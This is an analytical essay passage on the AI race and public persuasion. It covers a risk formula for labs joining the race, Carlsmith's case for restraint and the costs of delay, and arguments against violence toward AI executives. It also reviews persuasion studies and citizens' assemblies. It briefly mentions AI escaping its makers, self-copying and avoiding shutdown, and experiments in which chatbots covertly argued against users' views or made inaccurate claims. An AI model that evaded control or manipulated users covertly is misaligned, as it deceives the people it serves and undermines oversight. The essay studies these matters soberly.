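Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, deny that everything depends on superintelligence. They sort opinions by whether a person takes seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether the person takes seriously the bottlenecks to that transformation, such as regulation, professional norms and slow-moving organisations. They group many AI chief executives with some of the industry's strongest critics, because both expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. The opposite group treats existing institutions as fixed and wants AI to fit round them.

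Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they accept much of the inevitability claim. But they think human and organisational change will set the pace at which AI affects society, which leaves a great deal for argument and votes to decide even if nobody can slow frontier AI. For example, if an enthusiast predicted that superintelligence would soon cure nearly all diseases and a sceptic replied that clinical trials take years, Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster.

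Their position is weakest on loss of control. Clinical trials delay companies that obey the law, but they might not delay an AI system that had escaped its makers. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it would not make the essay wrong. What Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, including better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, would be useful whoever is right, though nobody knows whether it would be enough against a superintelligence.

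### Testing "someone worse will build it"

Some arithmetic shows when the case for taking part is sound. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if a careful developer leads the field and b the higher risk if a careless one does. Suppose that a careful developer has a probability p of leading if a certain newcomer stays out. The risk is then

pa + (1 − p)b.

If the newcomer joins the careful side, the probability that a careful developer leads rises by w. But another competitor makes everyone hurry, which adds s to the risk. The total is now

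(p + w)a + (1 − p − w)b + s.

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves s − w(b − a). Joining therefore lowers the risk only if

w(b − a) > s.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful developer leads and 20 per cent if a careless one does, and a careful newcomer joining the race raises the chance of a careful leader by 20 percentage points. That lowers the risk by 2 percentage points (0.2 × 0.10). If joining also speeds up the race, and the extra speed adds 3 points, the overall risk rises by 1 point, even though the newcomer is more careful than its rivals.

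| Situation | a | b | w | Gain | s | Effect of joining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals somewhat less careful | 10% | 20% | 0.2 | 2 points | 3 points | Risk rises by 1 point |
| Rivals far less careful | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 8 points | 3 points | Risk falls by 5 points |
| Joining hardly speeds up the race | 10% | 20% | 0.2 | 2 points | 1 point | Risk falls by 1 point |
| Hardly anyone can control the AI | 90% | 95% | 0.2 | 1 point | 3 points | Risk rises by 2 points |

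The last row helps to explain why Yudkowsky and Amodei disagree about joining the race, although both think others would carry on if one company stopped. If even careful developers would almost certainly lose control, it hardly matters which developer leads. The case for joining is strongest for someone who is moderately afraid and thinks a developer's care makes a large difference.

People who make this case tend to say a lot about b and very little about s. A new company attracts money and researchers to the field, and its successes show rivals what is possible. OpenAI gave Google a serious competitor, and Anthropic later became one to OpenAI. It's also easy to overestimate w, because a company that takes the lead from another careful company has not raised the chance that a careful one leads.

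The value of a isn't fixed either, because a company that joins a race may become less careful. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt the company too much. For example, if joining raises the careful side's chance of leading from 30 to 50 per cent, but the extra competition raises a from 10 to 15 per cent, the overall risk rises from 17 to 17.5 per cent, even if s is zero.

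The argument for staying in the race is especially weak for a company that is far behind. *Pause from behind*, another LessWrong post, describes two developers racing to superintelligence. The longer they pause, the lower the risk that it escapes control. Under certain conditions, the developer that is behind improves its own chance of survival by stopping, which the post calls "Losing Heroically". By the formula, a company that adds only 0.02 to the careful side's chance of leading contributes a gain of 0.2 points when b − a is 10 points. The pressure it puts on the leader could easily do more harm than that. The case for stopping assumes that the leader would use the extra time for safety, which a careless leader might not do.

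The formula leaves out some good that a frontier company can do without leading, such as studying dangerous models firsthand or telling governments what to expect. It also leaves out who would hold power if nothing went wrong, which is a large part of Amodei's case. Anyone who adds these to the left-hand side should also count what the company could have done outside the race.

Individual engineers often say that somebody else would take their job if they left. Yudkowsky agrees that other researchers would step in, "whether or not you consider it an excuse". Being replaceable may reduce an engineer's share of the blame. But if an engineer is easy to replace, w is close to zero as well as s, so the engineer isn't making the company much safer by staying. The number who leave also matters, because a company can replace one experienced researcher fairly easily but would struggle to replace half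 of them at once. This partly supports the open letter by Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which he addressed to the researchers he had trained and to those who had trained on his work.

### An argument every competitor can use

OpenAI's founders could say that someone worse would build AI if they didn't, and Anthropic's founders could say the same when they left OpenAI. American and Chinese companies can say it of each other. Suppose five companies each expect to lower the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points by being more careful than the others, and to raise it by 3 points by speeding up the race, so all five join. If they are in fact equally careful, none of them lowers the risk, and together they raise it by 15 points.

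However, some who use the argument may be right. Five companies can't all be the most careful, but one of them may well be, and the world may be safer with it in the race. A general rule against using the argument wouldn't help much, since the developers who obeyed it would probably be the careful ones.

The objection does show that a founder's confidence is poor evidence, because a careless founder would feel it too. Bengio admits that he long played down colleagues' warnings about his own field, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could continue work he loved. People running a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars have at least as strong a motive to do the same.

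Outsiders can supply better evidence, for example by inspecting a company's safety tests or looking at what it has given up to be cautious. The company could also announce in advance which findings would make it stop. Amodei has partly done this by saying that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, but he named no specific finding, and Anthropic would make the judgement itself.

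### Carlsmith on restraint

The formula takes the race as given, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, considers what it would take to slow it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that developing AI safely depends on progress in safety research, the ability to evaluate risks, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back AI when safety requires it. Restraint gives safety research the time it needs. Some people admit that survival might require a long delay but refuse to consider one. Carlsmith replies that their plan for that situation is to die.

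A single developer can hold back without anyone else's consent, either by "burning a lead", which means using its head start to work on safety without falling behind, or by dropping out of the race. But a lead lasts only until the others catch up, and if the developer drops out, the others carry on. So Carlsmith puts more weight on developers slowing down together.

Carlsmith is most hopeful about national law. A regulator could require a company to show that its next model is safe before training it, much as regulators do for aircraft and nuclear power stations, while companies continued to compete. Restraint between countries would require treaties, inspections, export controls and perhaps threats. He thinks the race between the United States and China may be a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to. If so, assuming that cooperation will fail makes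 it less likely.

The chips used for frontier AI come from a few suppliers and fill large buildings that use a lot of power, so governments can keep track of them, but better algorithms are much harder to control. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the computing power of a leader that has stopped would catch up in a little over two years (about 3.3 halvings). With a hundredth, it would take roughly four and a half years (about 6.6 halvings). Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or it might speed up with help from AI. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but that a pause would be very hard to sustain for decades.

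Many advocates of a halt say little about how it would end. Carlsmith prefers standards for each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step once a developer meets them. He also wants safety research to continue in the meantime, including research done by AI systems, since human researchers are few and slow.

### What delay costs

A slowdown would delay the benefits of AI even if everyone complied with it. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people now alive. If a safe superintelligence could greatly extend human life, everyone who dies waiting for it loses that chance. Bostrom therefore favours a delay of a few years at most. In his analysis, the initial danger matters less than how fast it falls, so his conclusion can hold even if superintelligence would at first be 99 per cent likely to kill everyone.

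Suppose a year's delay makes superintelligence one percentage point less likely to cause a catastrophe, and a safe superintelligence would eliminate the other risks. Whether the delay is worthwhile then depends on how large those risks are.

| Risk that continues during the delay | Size per year | Result of one year's delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other existential catastrophes, on Carlsmith's estimate | 0.1% | Gain of 0.9 points |
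| Death of a living person, on Carlsmith's estimate | 0.75% | Gain of 0.25 points |
| Death of a living person, on Bostrom's estimate | 2.5% | Loss of 1.5 points |

Carlsmith gets his figure for individuals by dividing about 60 million deaths a year by about 8 billion people. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and one fortieth is 2.5 per cent. The dispute matters less to someone who cares about future generations, because the existential risk in the first row then matters most. For that reason Carlsmith thinks a delay of several years would probably be worthwhile. He warns that it would stop being worthwhile if safety research became very slow, or if other dangers grew, such as weaker AI systems helping people to make biological weapons. Anyone who demands a formal proof of safety before development resumes is ignoring these drawbacks of delay.

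Carlsmith's biggest worry about restraint in practice is that it could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve AI systems without building any, just as an aviation authority certifies aircraft it doesn't make. This is harder between rival countries. International inspectors might have to study an American model's algorithms to judge whether it was safe, and the United States would fear that some inspectors would pass what they learned to China. The countries could avoid this problem by sharing everything in a joint project, or one country could become strong enough to impose restraint on the rest. Either way, a few people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Finding every secret research project would also take surveillance on a scale that Carlsmith finds frightening.

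*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues against restrictive safety rules because of a similar fear. It warns that if powerful models are available only to groups that can afford to train them or are willing to steal them, those groups could become more powerful than any state. It recommends open-source development instead, so that anyone can use and study the models. This would spread power more widely, but nobody can recall a model after publishing it, so openness is dangerous if some models are too risky for anyone to have. Carlsmith points out that unrestrained development can also concentrate power, in companies as well as governments, and that a slower pace might give societies time to build checks on that power.

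A slowdown could also favour authoritarian countries, either by giving them time to catch up or because only democracies observed it. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this. Failed restraint could also do harm, by provoking a backlash or by letting progress build up and then reach society all at once.

Many people dismiss restraint because they think it will never happen. Carlsmith agrees that it is unlikely between countries, but says that the value of trying depends on how much trying would change the odds. Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, a good slowdown would halve that, and a campaign makes such a slowdown one percentage point more likely. The campaign then lowers the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points, equivalent to saving about four million of the 8 billion people now alive. It could be one of the most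 useful things anyone does, even though it will almost certainly fail. The same effort might achieve even more in safety research, however, and Carlsmith disagrees with those who would give up safety research to work only on a ban.

### Does near-certain doom justify force?

On 10 April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and officers found a manifesto advocating the killing of AI executives and investors, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* in the Wall Street Journal (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). The man pleaded not guilty. Experts cited in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) say that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

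Someone who believes that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and that nobody will listen to arguments, might conclude that any act that could stop it is justified, including violence. Some opponents of regulation say that fear of extinction must lead to violence, and treat this as a reason to reject the fear. Yudkowsky answers that whether a belief can inspire violence has no bearing on whether it is true.

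The reasoning fails even if AI is as dangerous as he thinks. If AI will arrive whatever anyone does, violence is as useless as argument. If people can stop it only by acting together, one person attacking an executive won't stop it either. Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of a halt, argues that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the company down, its owners would replace him, and if a government ruined one AI company, others would buy its share of the chips. A ban works only if it applies everywhere, and no individual can impose one. Violence also makes the public less sympathetic to a movement. Yudkowsky quotes accelerationists who taunt their opponents for not being violent, and infers that these accelerationists expect violence to help their own side.

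He adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often, at least in states with working police forces. A commenter on his essay who had reviewed the research was 90 per cent confident that peaceful protest works and 80 per cent confident that violent protest doesn't. Another commenter doubted such findings, arguing that violent movements that win can hide or excuse what they did and that few scholars would want to publish the opposite result.

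Yudkowsky mainly argues that violence would not work, because he expects this argument to convince even readers who are unmoved by moral objections. But someone who believes he has found an attack that would work could dismiss it. There are better reasons to refuse. The forecast of doom may be wrong, and informed people dispute it, whereas the victim's death would be certain and permanent. In a democracy, opponents of AI can also publish, organise, sue and vote. One commenter objected that governments can act lawlessly too, as Charles I did before Parliament took up arms against him. This is a fair point about governments in general, but it does not justify attacking people whose conduct the public could still outlaw.

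Yudkowsky does support the use of force through law. People can learn what a law requires and avoid punishment by obeying it, which isn't possible with a stranger carrying a petrol bomb. He wants the treaty enforced the same way, with clear warnings first. In Time in 2023, he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". After an attack on Altman's property, Shapira debated this sentence with John Alioto, an AI engineer, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*. Alioto called it violent rhetoric that had helped create the situation at the time, and Shapira strongly disagreed.

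The sentence is about what governments should do to uphold an international ban, so it is unfair to read it as encouragement to individuals. A more serious objection, raised by a commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, is that the proposal also covers countries that never signed the treaty. An airstrike on one of them would be an act of war, however clearly the signatories had announced it. Yudkowsky would accept a strike even on nuclear-armed North Korea, because he doubts that it would retaliate and thinks superintelligence would be worse. That judgement depends heavily on doom being nearly certain. A government that put the risk from AI at 10 per cent would have much more reason to fear the war, and Carlsmith warns that a war between great powers could itself endanger humanity's future.

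Yudkowsky does not think persuasion is futile either, since a treaty would first require convincing the American and Chinese governments of the danger. He recalls being asked about a proposal to ban new data centres in the United States until there were sensible regulations, and replying that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. The proposal's backers later added a ban on exporting data-centre chips to countries without similar rules, and Yudkowsky was amazed that his words had "plausibly had any effect whatsoever".

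## What argument changes, and in whom

The most defensible form of the inevitability claim is that arguments do not change what people do when their decisions determine the outcome. Yudkowsky was amazed to have influenced a proposal, which suggests that even campaigners half expect this. Researchers have tested how far reasons move people, using tens of thousands of participants, but nearly all were members of the public, who affect frontier AI mainly through their votes. The evidence about the heads of AI companies is much thinner because nobody can randomly assign them to hear an argument.

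### Warning the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The warnings about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. There was no consistent sign that these warnings distracted people from present harms, which participants considered more likely than extinction. Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up, so it is unclear how long the change lasted.

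Longer texts also have an effect. In Hou, Hao and colleagues' *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. But the evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI, the worry on which most arguments for a pause depend. The other 718 participants read neutral articles, and describing AI in human terms made little difference to their views, so the content of a warning probably matters more than its style.

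Nate Soares put the full case to an audience at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered a moderator's objections for about 35 and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after. They were asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

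| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience was sympathetic, there was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him. The pattern in the table is still plausible. Arguments mostly persuade people who have not heard them before, so warnings about AI will probably change fewer minds as they become familiar.

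Arguments also change fewer minds when somebody answers them. The research group AI Impacts showed single arguments for AI risk to about 570 Americans, in a poll it admits was small and scrappy. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that 20 per cent of people in the main round raised their estimate of the danger and 15 per cent lowered it, and that the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. In an earlier round, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it (21 against 7). They also included a dummy argument, that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it more compelling than most of the real ones, so some of the movement in such surveys must be noise. The argument that experts are worried, which campaigners use constantly, did worst.

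### What voters want, and what they say about China

Most Americans already think somebody should restrain AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. Most of the poll's policy questions made people choose between two options after hearing the strongest objection to each.

| The choice | First option | Second option |
| --- | --- | --- |
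| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Voters in this poll prefer a ban to doing nothing by more than three to one, but they prefer standards to a ban by three to one, so a campaigner could truthfully report that they favour a ban and an opponent that they reject one. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes a poll in which 64 per cent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and the wording "until it is proven safe" makes a pause sound hard to refuse.

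Smaller changes of wording matter too. In 2023 the polling company YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed that letter, and 58 to 61 per cent supported a pause. When another research group said that "some" leaders had signed it, 51 per cent supported a pause. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, which recounts both polls, put a similar question to students at elite Chinese universities. Among these students, 35 per cent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months and 43 per cent opposed it. Students do not set Chinese policy, but their answers are a reason not to assume that American opinion is typical.

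The most useful polls mention China, because "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument against restraint. America's New Majority Project asked the same people twice whether they wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. Support rose from 19 to 33 per cent after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. This is a large shift for a single consideration, but two thirds still did not support such policies. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters still preferred stricter rules when told that these might make the country lose its lead.

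Many Americans think the United States has already lost that lead. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 36 per cent said China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent said the United States was, and a third were unsure. The China argument has more force against treaties than against national rules, since 74 per cent of people in the New Majority poll did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement to limit AI. Good verification might raise that trust, but another warning about the danger would do little to change it.

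### Eight weeks of argument between experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who know a lot about AI risk can reach agreement through argument. It recruited 11 specialists in relevant fields who were worried about AI, and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. For eight weeks the two groups read, wrote and held video calls together, in what is called an adversarial collaboration. The median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group, according to the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

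The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and many participants said their figures had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

The sceptics and the worried group understood each other, since each could summarise the other's case well. Both expected AI to surpass people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, so they largely agreed about the technology. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The median date at which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the worried group.

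The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, but said they would change their minds if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Even that might not bring the groups together. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. By the standard rule for revising probabilities, a sceptic at 0.12 per cent should move to about 1.2 per cent, and a worried participant at 20 per cent should move to about 71 per cent. Both would have responded correctly to the evidence, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70. To bring the sceptic up to 20 per cent, the result would have to be about 200 times as likely, rather than ten.

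The project is strong evidence that debate rarely makes informed opponents agree on a probability, but weaker evidence that debate is useless. The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, and most had presumably already met the main arguments, like the Harvard audience members who hardly changed their views. Opponents may also be able to agree on a policy without agreeing on a probability. A 0.12 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to nearly 10 million expected deaths, and many of the sceptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high.

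The forecasting record so far doesn't show which group to believe, either. The collaboration followed a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

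The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel, which it asked about catastrophes in May and June 2026. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, so the results are not comparable with those of 2023. The median expert puts the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI advances slowly until 2030, and at 10 per cent if it advances rapidly. These experts evidently expect to learn more from events than from further debate.

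The same panel did not think unrestrained development was inevitable. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had already chosen to withhold a model called Mythos.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

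Most research on persuasion now uses AI systems as the persuaders, because they can hold thousands of conversations under controlled conditions. The topics are usually ordinary political issues, so the results apply only indirectly to arguments about AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes. The conversations moved people an average of about 9 points towards the model's side.

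Facts and evidence worked best. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, and one told to supply information moved them 10.6. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. Tailoring the case to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible.

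Accuracy suffered, however. Fact-checks rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate overall, but for one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the figure fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was instructed to use information. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. Lying does not seem to explain the persuasiveness, since a model instructed to invent facts was no more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

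A later contest between AI and human experts supports this explanation. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Their typical reply was 294 words long, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared, though the debaters had also received coaching by then.

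Five to ten months later, most of the effect had gone.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. A campaign that persuaded voters in spring to support slower AI development would therefore need to keep making its case until they voted in autumn.

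People outside experiments also have to be willing to listen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in everyday life. For some of them, it quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, when the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these people had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). A single open conversation about the policy moved other participants by 0.36, about ten times as far. In terms of votes for a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. Even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, 40 per cent of the covert group never encountered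 the subject.

AI companies have a stake in what the public thinks about slowing AI, and could in principle use their chatbots to influence it. Reassuringly, doing so secretly appears difficult, at least on an issue that people seldom raise. Hackenburg and Wagner's team worries more about companies deciding which positions their models will argue for. The experiment is less encouraging for campaigners, because it suggests that their main difficulty is getting people to hear their arguments.

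### Is this rational persuasion?

The most persuasive conversations did include reasons, but persuasion is rational only if people can assess the reasons, and the participants were poor at that. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People who heard a higher proportion of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

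It can be reasonable to rely on claims you cannot check, as a patient does with a doctor. If four claims in five are true, a long list of them is some evidence. But a persuader selects the claims that help its side, so a long list may reflect only its effort. The basic-income experiment shows this problem because the chatbot argued against each person's existing view. In the open conversations, it moved supporters 0.42 standard deviations against the policy and opponents 0.22 in favour of it. Both groups may have learned something from hearing the other side, but a conversation's success in persuading someone is no evidence that its conclusion was right.

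The same caution applies to warnings about AI. When Soares's audience raised their estimates of the danger, they may have been responding well to good arguments or deferring to a fluent speaker, and the survey doesn't show which. Better evidence would come from people who had heard both sides at equal length, had time to check the facts, and still held their new opinion months later.

### Fear without a way out

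People may also accept a warning and then avoid thinking about it. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening health messages sometimes fail. In this model, people who hear of a threat first judge how serious it is and whether it is likely to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended response works and whether they can carry it out. People who think they have a workable response try to control the danger, while those who think they have none try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting the messenger. A smoker who believes he can quit may do so after reading about lung cancer, but one who is sure he can't may stop reading about it.

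Health research offers stronger evidence for telling people how to respond to a threat than for the prediction that frightening them will backfire. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled more than a hundred papers on frightening messages. They found that the messages worked better when they included advice on what to do, but found no conditions in which the messages did harm.

A workable response is harder to offer for AI than for smoking. A smoker who quits benefits whether or not anyone else does, but a citizen who demands a slowdown achieves almost nothing alone. To act, people therefore have to believe both that a slowdown would work and that enough others will demand it. A speaker who calls AI deadly and unstoppable undermines both beliefs, and so helps make the prediction come true. Many people already seem to have these doubts. About half of the respondents in the Future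 of Life Institute poll expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, although most wanted the opposite.

Direct evidence about AI is scarce. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thoughts of their own death. It recommends talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. But Hoes and Gilardi found that people also think nearer harms are more likely, so avoiding thoughts of death may not be why messages about nearer harms work better.

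*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tried to make the distant threat of climate change vivid to American parents by showing them AI-written letters from the future. The letters increased the parents' empathy with people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on the parents' donations or support for climate policy. Greater empathy was evidently not enough to change either, although the experiment did not test whether also offering a workable response to the threat would have helped.

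A message of inevitable doom probably discourages people from acting, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. A good test would give two groups the same warning about AI, tell only one of them how a law or treaty could reduce the danger, and count how many people in each group wrote to their representatives.

### Changed opinions and unchanged conduct

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did as well as what they thought. AI models talked to British adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, which the adults could then sign with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

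The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, raising signatures by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised them by 21.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. Eight strategies are too few to be certain that changing opinions and getting people to act are unconnected. But since most American voters already want AI restrained, campaigners might achieve more by giving them something specific to do than by telling them again how dangerous AI is.

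People who run AI companies or governments have far more to lose than someone signing a petition, which is free and takes a minute. What is known about these decision-makers comes from individual cases. Senator Blumenthal, for example, proposed licences after hearing from researchers who wanted a pause, and several executives and employees of AI companies changed their position on slowing down during 2026. These cases show that decision-makers can change course after hearing arguments, but not how often the arguments were the cause.

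None of the experiments put people in competition with one another, either. A company head who becomes convinced of the danger may still act as before if they are certain that rivals will race, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the argument had failed to persuade them.

The effect of persuasion depends on how many people it has to convince. Suppose an argument has a 60 per cent chance of convincing each of five company heads, independently, and that each will slow down only if all the others do. The chance that it convinces all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. Now suppose that a commission of five can bind every company by majority vote, and that the argument has the same chance with each member. It convinces at least three of them 68 per cent of the time. The commission does better because it can also bind people the argument did not convince. However, it could not bind companies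 in another country. If two governments each had a 60 per cent chance of being convinced and both had to agree, the chance of success would be 36 per cent.

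## Whether public deliberation and votes reach the decisions

In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The Trump administration rejected a slowdown anyway, so public opinion evidently does not turn into policy by itself.

Citizens can change what happens only if somebody asks them the right question, they have the information to answer it, and they reach a conclusion. AI companies keep some of that information secret. A government or company must then be willing to act on the conclusion, although lobbyists may be urging it not to. If the aim is to slow frontier AI, rivals abroad have to slow down too. Many other decisions about AI, such as where to build a data centre or what a chatbot may say to a child, do not depend on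 what rivals abroad do.

### Choosing citizens by lot

A mini-public is a body of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. The longer ones are usually called citizens' assemblies. DemocracyNext says that organisers around the world have held more than 1,000 mini-publics. It credits mini-publics with reducing polarisation and producing well-reasoned recommendations, but admits that they are slow, costly and hard to scale up. A lottery brings in people who would never stand for election, and lobbyists cannot court the members in advance because nobody knows who they will be.

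In practice, the lottery is only partly random. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that met for four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The government's statistical office drew 7,000 addresses at random, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing to attend. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers, giving people from under-represented groups a better chance.

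Only about 2.5 per cent of the people invited had volunteered. They were better educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The weighted draw more than corrected the imbalance in education. Of the final 40 members, 37.5 per cent had a university-level education, compared with 49 per cent of the volunteers and 44 per cent of the respondents. The draw did little to correct the political imbalance, since 8 per cent of the members placed themselves on the right, compared with 7 per cent of the volunteers and 11 per cent of the respondents. It also could not correct for anything the questionnaire had not measured.

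Forty people are also too few to measure public opinion. In the questionnaire, 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. If that were true of the whole public, the share in a perfectly random group of 40 would have a standard error of

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 40) ≈ 7.6 percentage points,

so about one group in twenty would be wrong by more than 15 points. A view held by 5 per cent of the public would have no supporter at all in 13 per cent of such groups (0.95⁴⁰). An assembly this small is useful for the proposals its members work out and the reasons they give, and much less so for counting heads.

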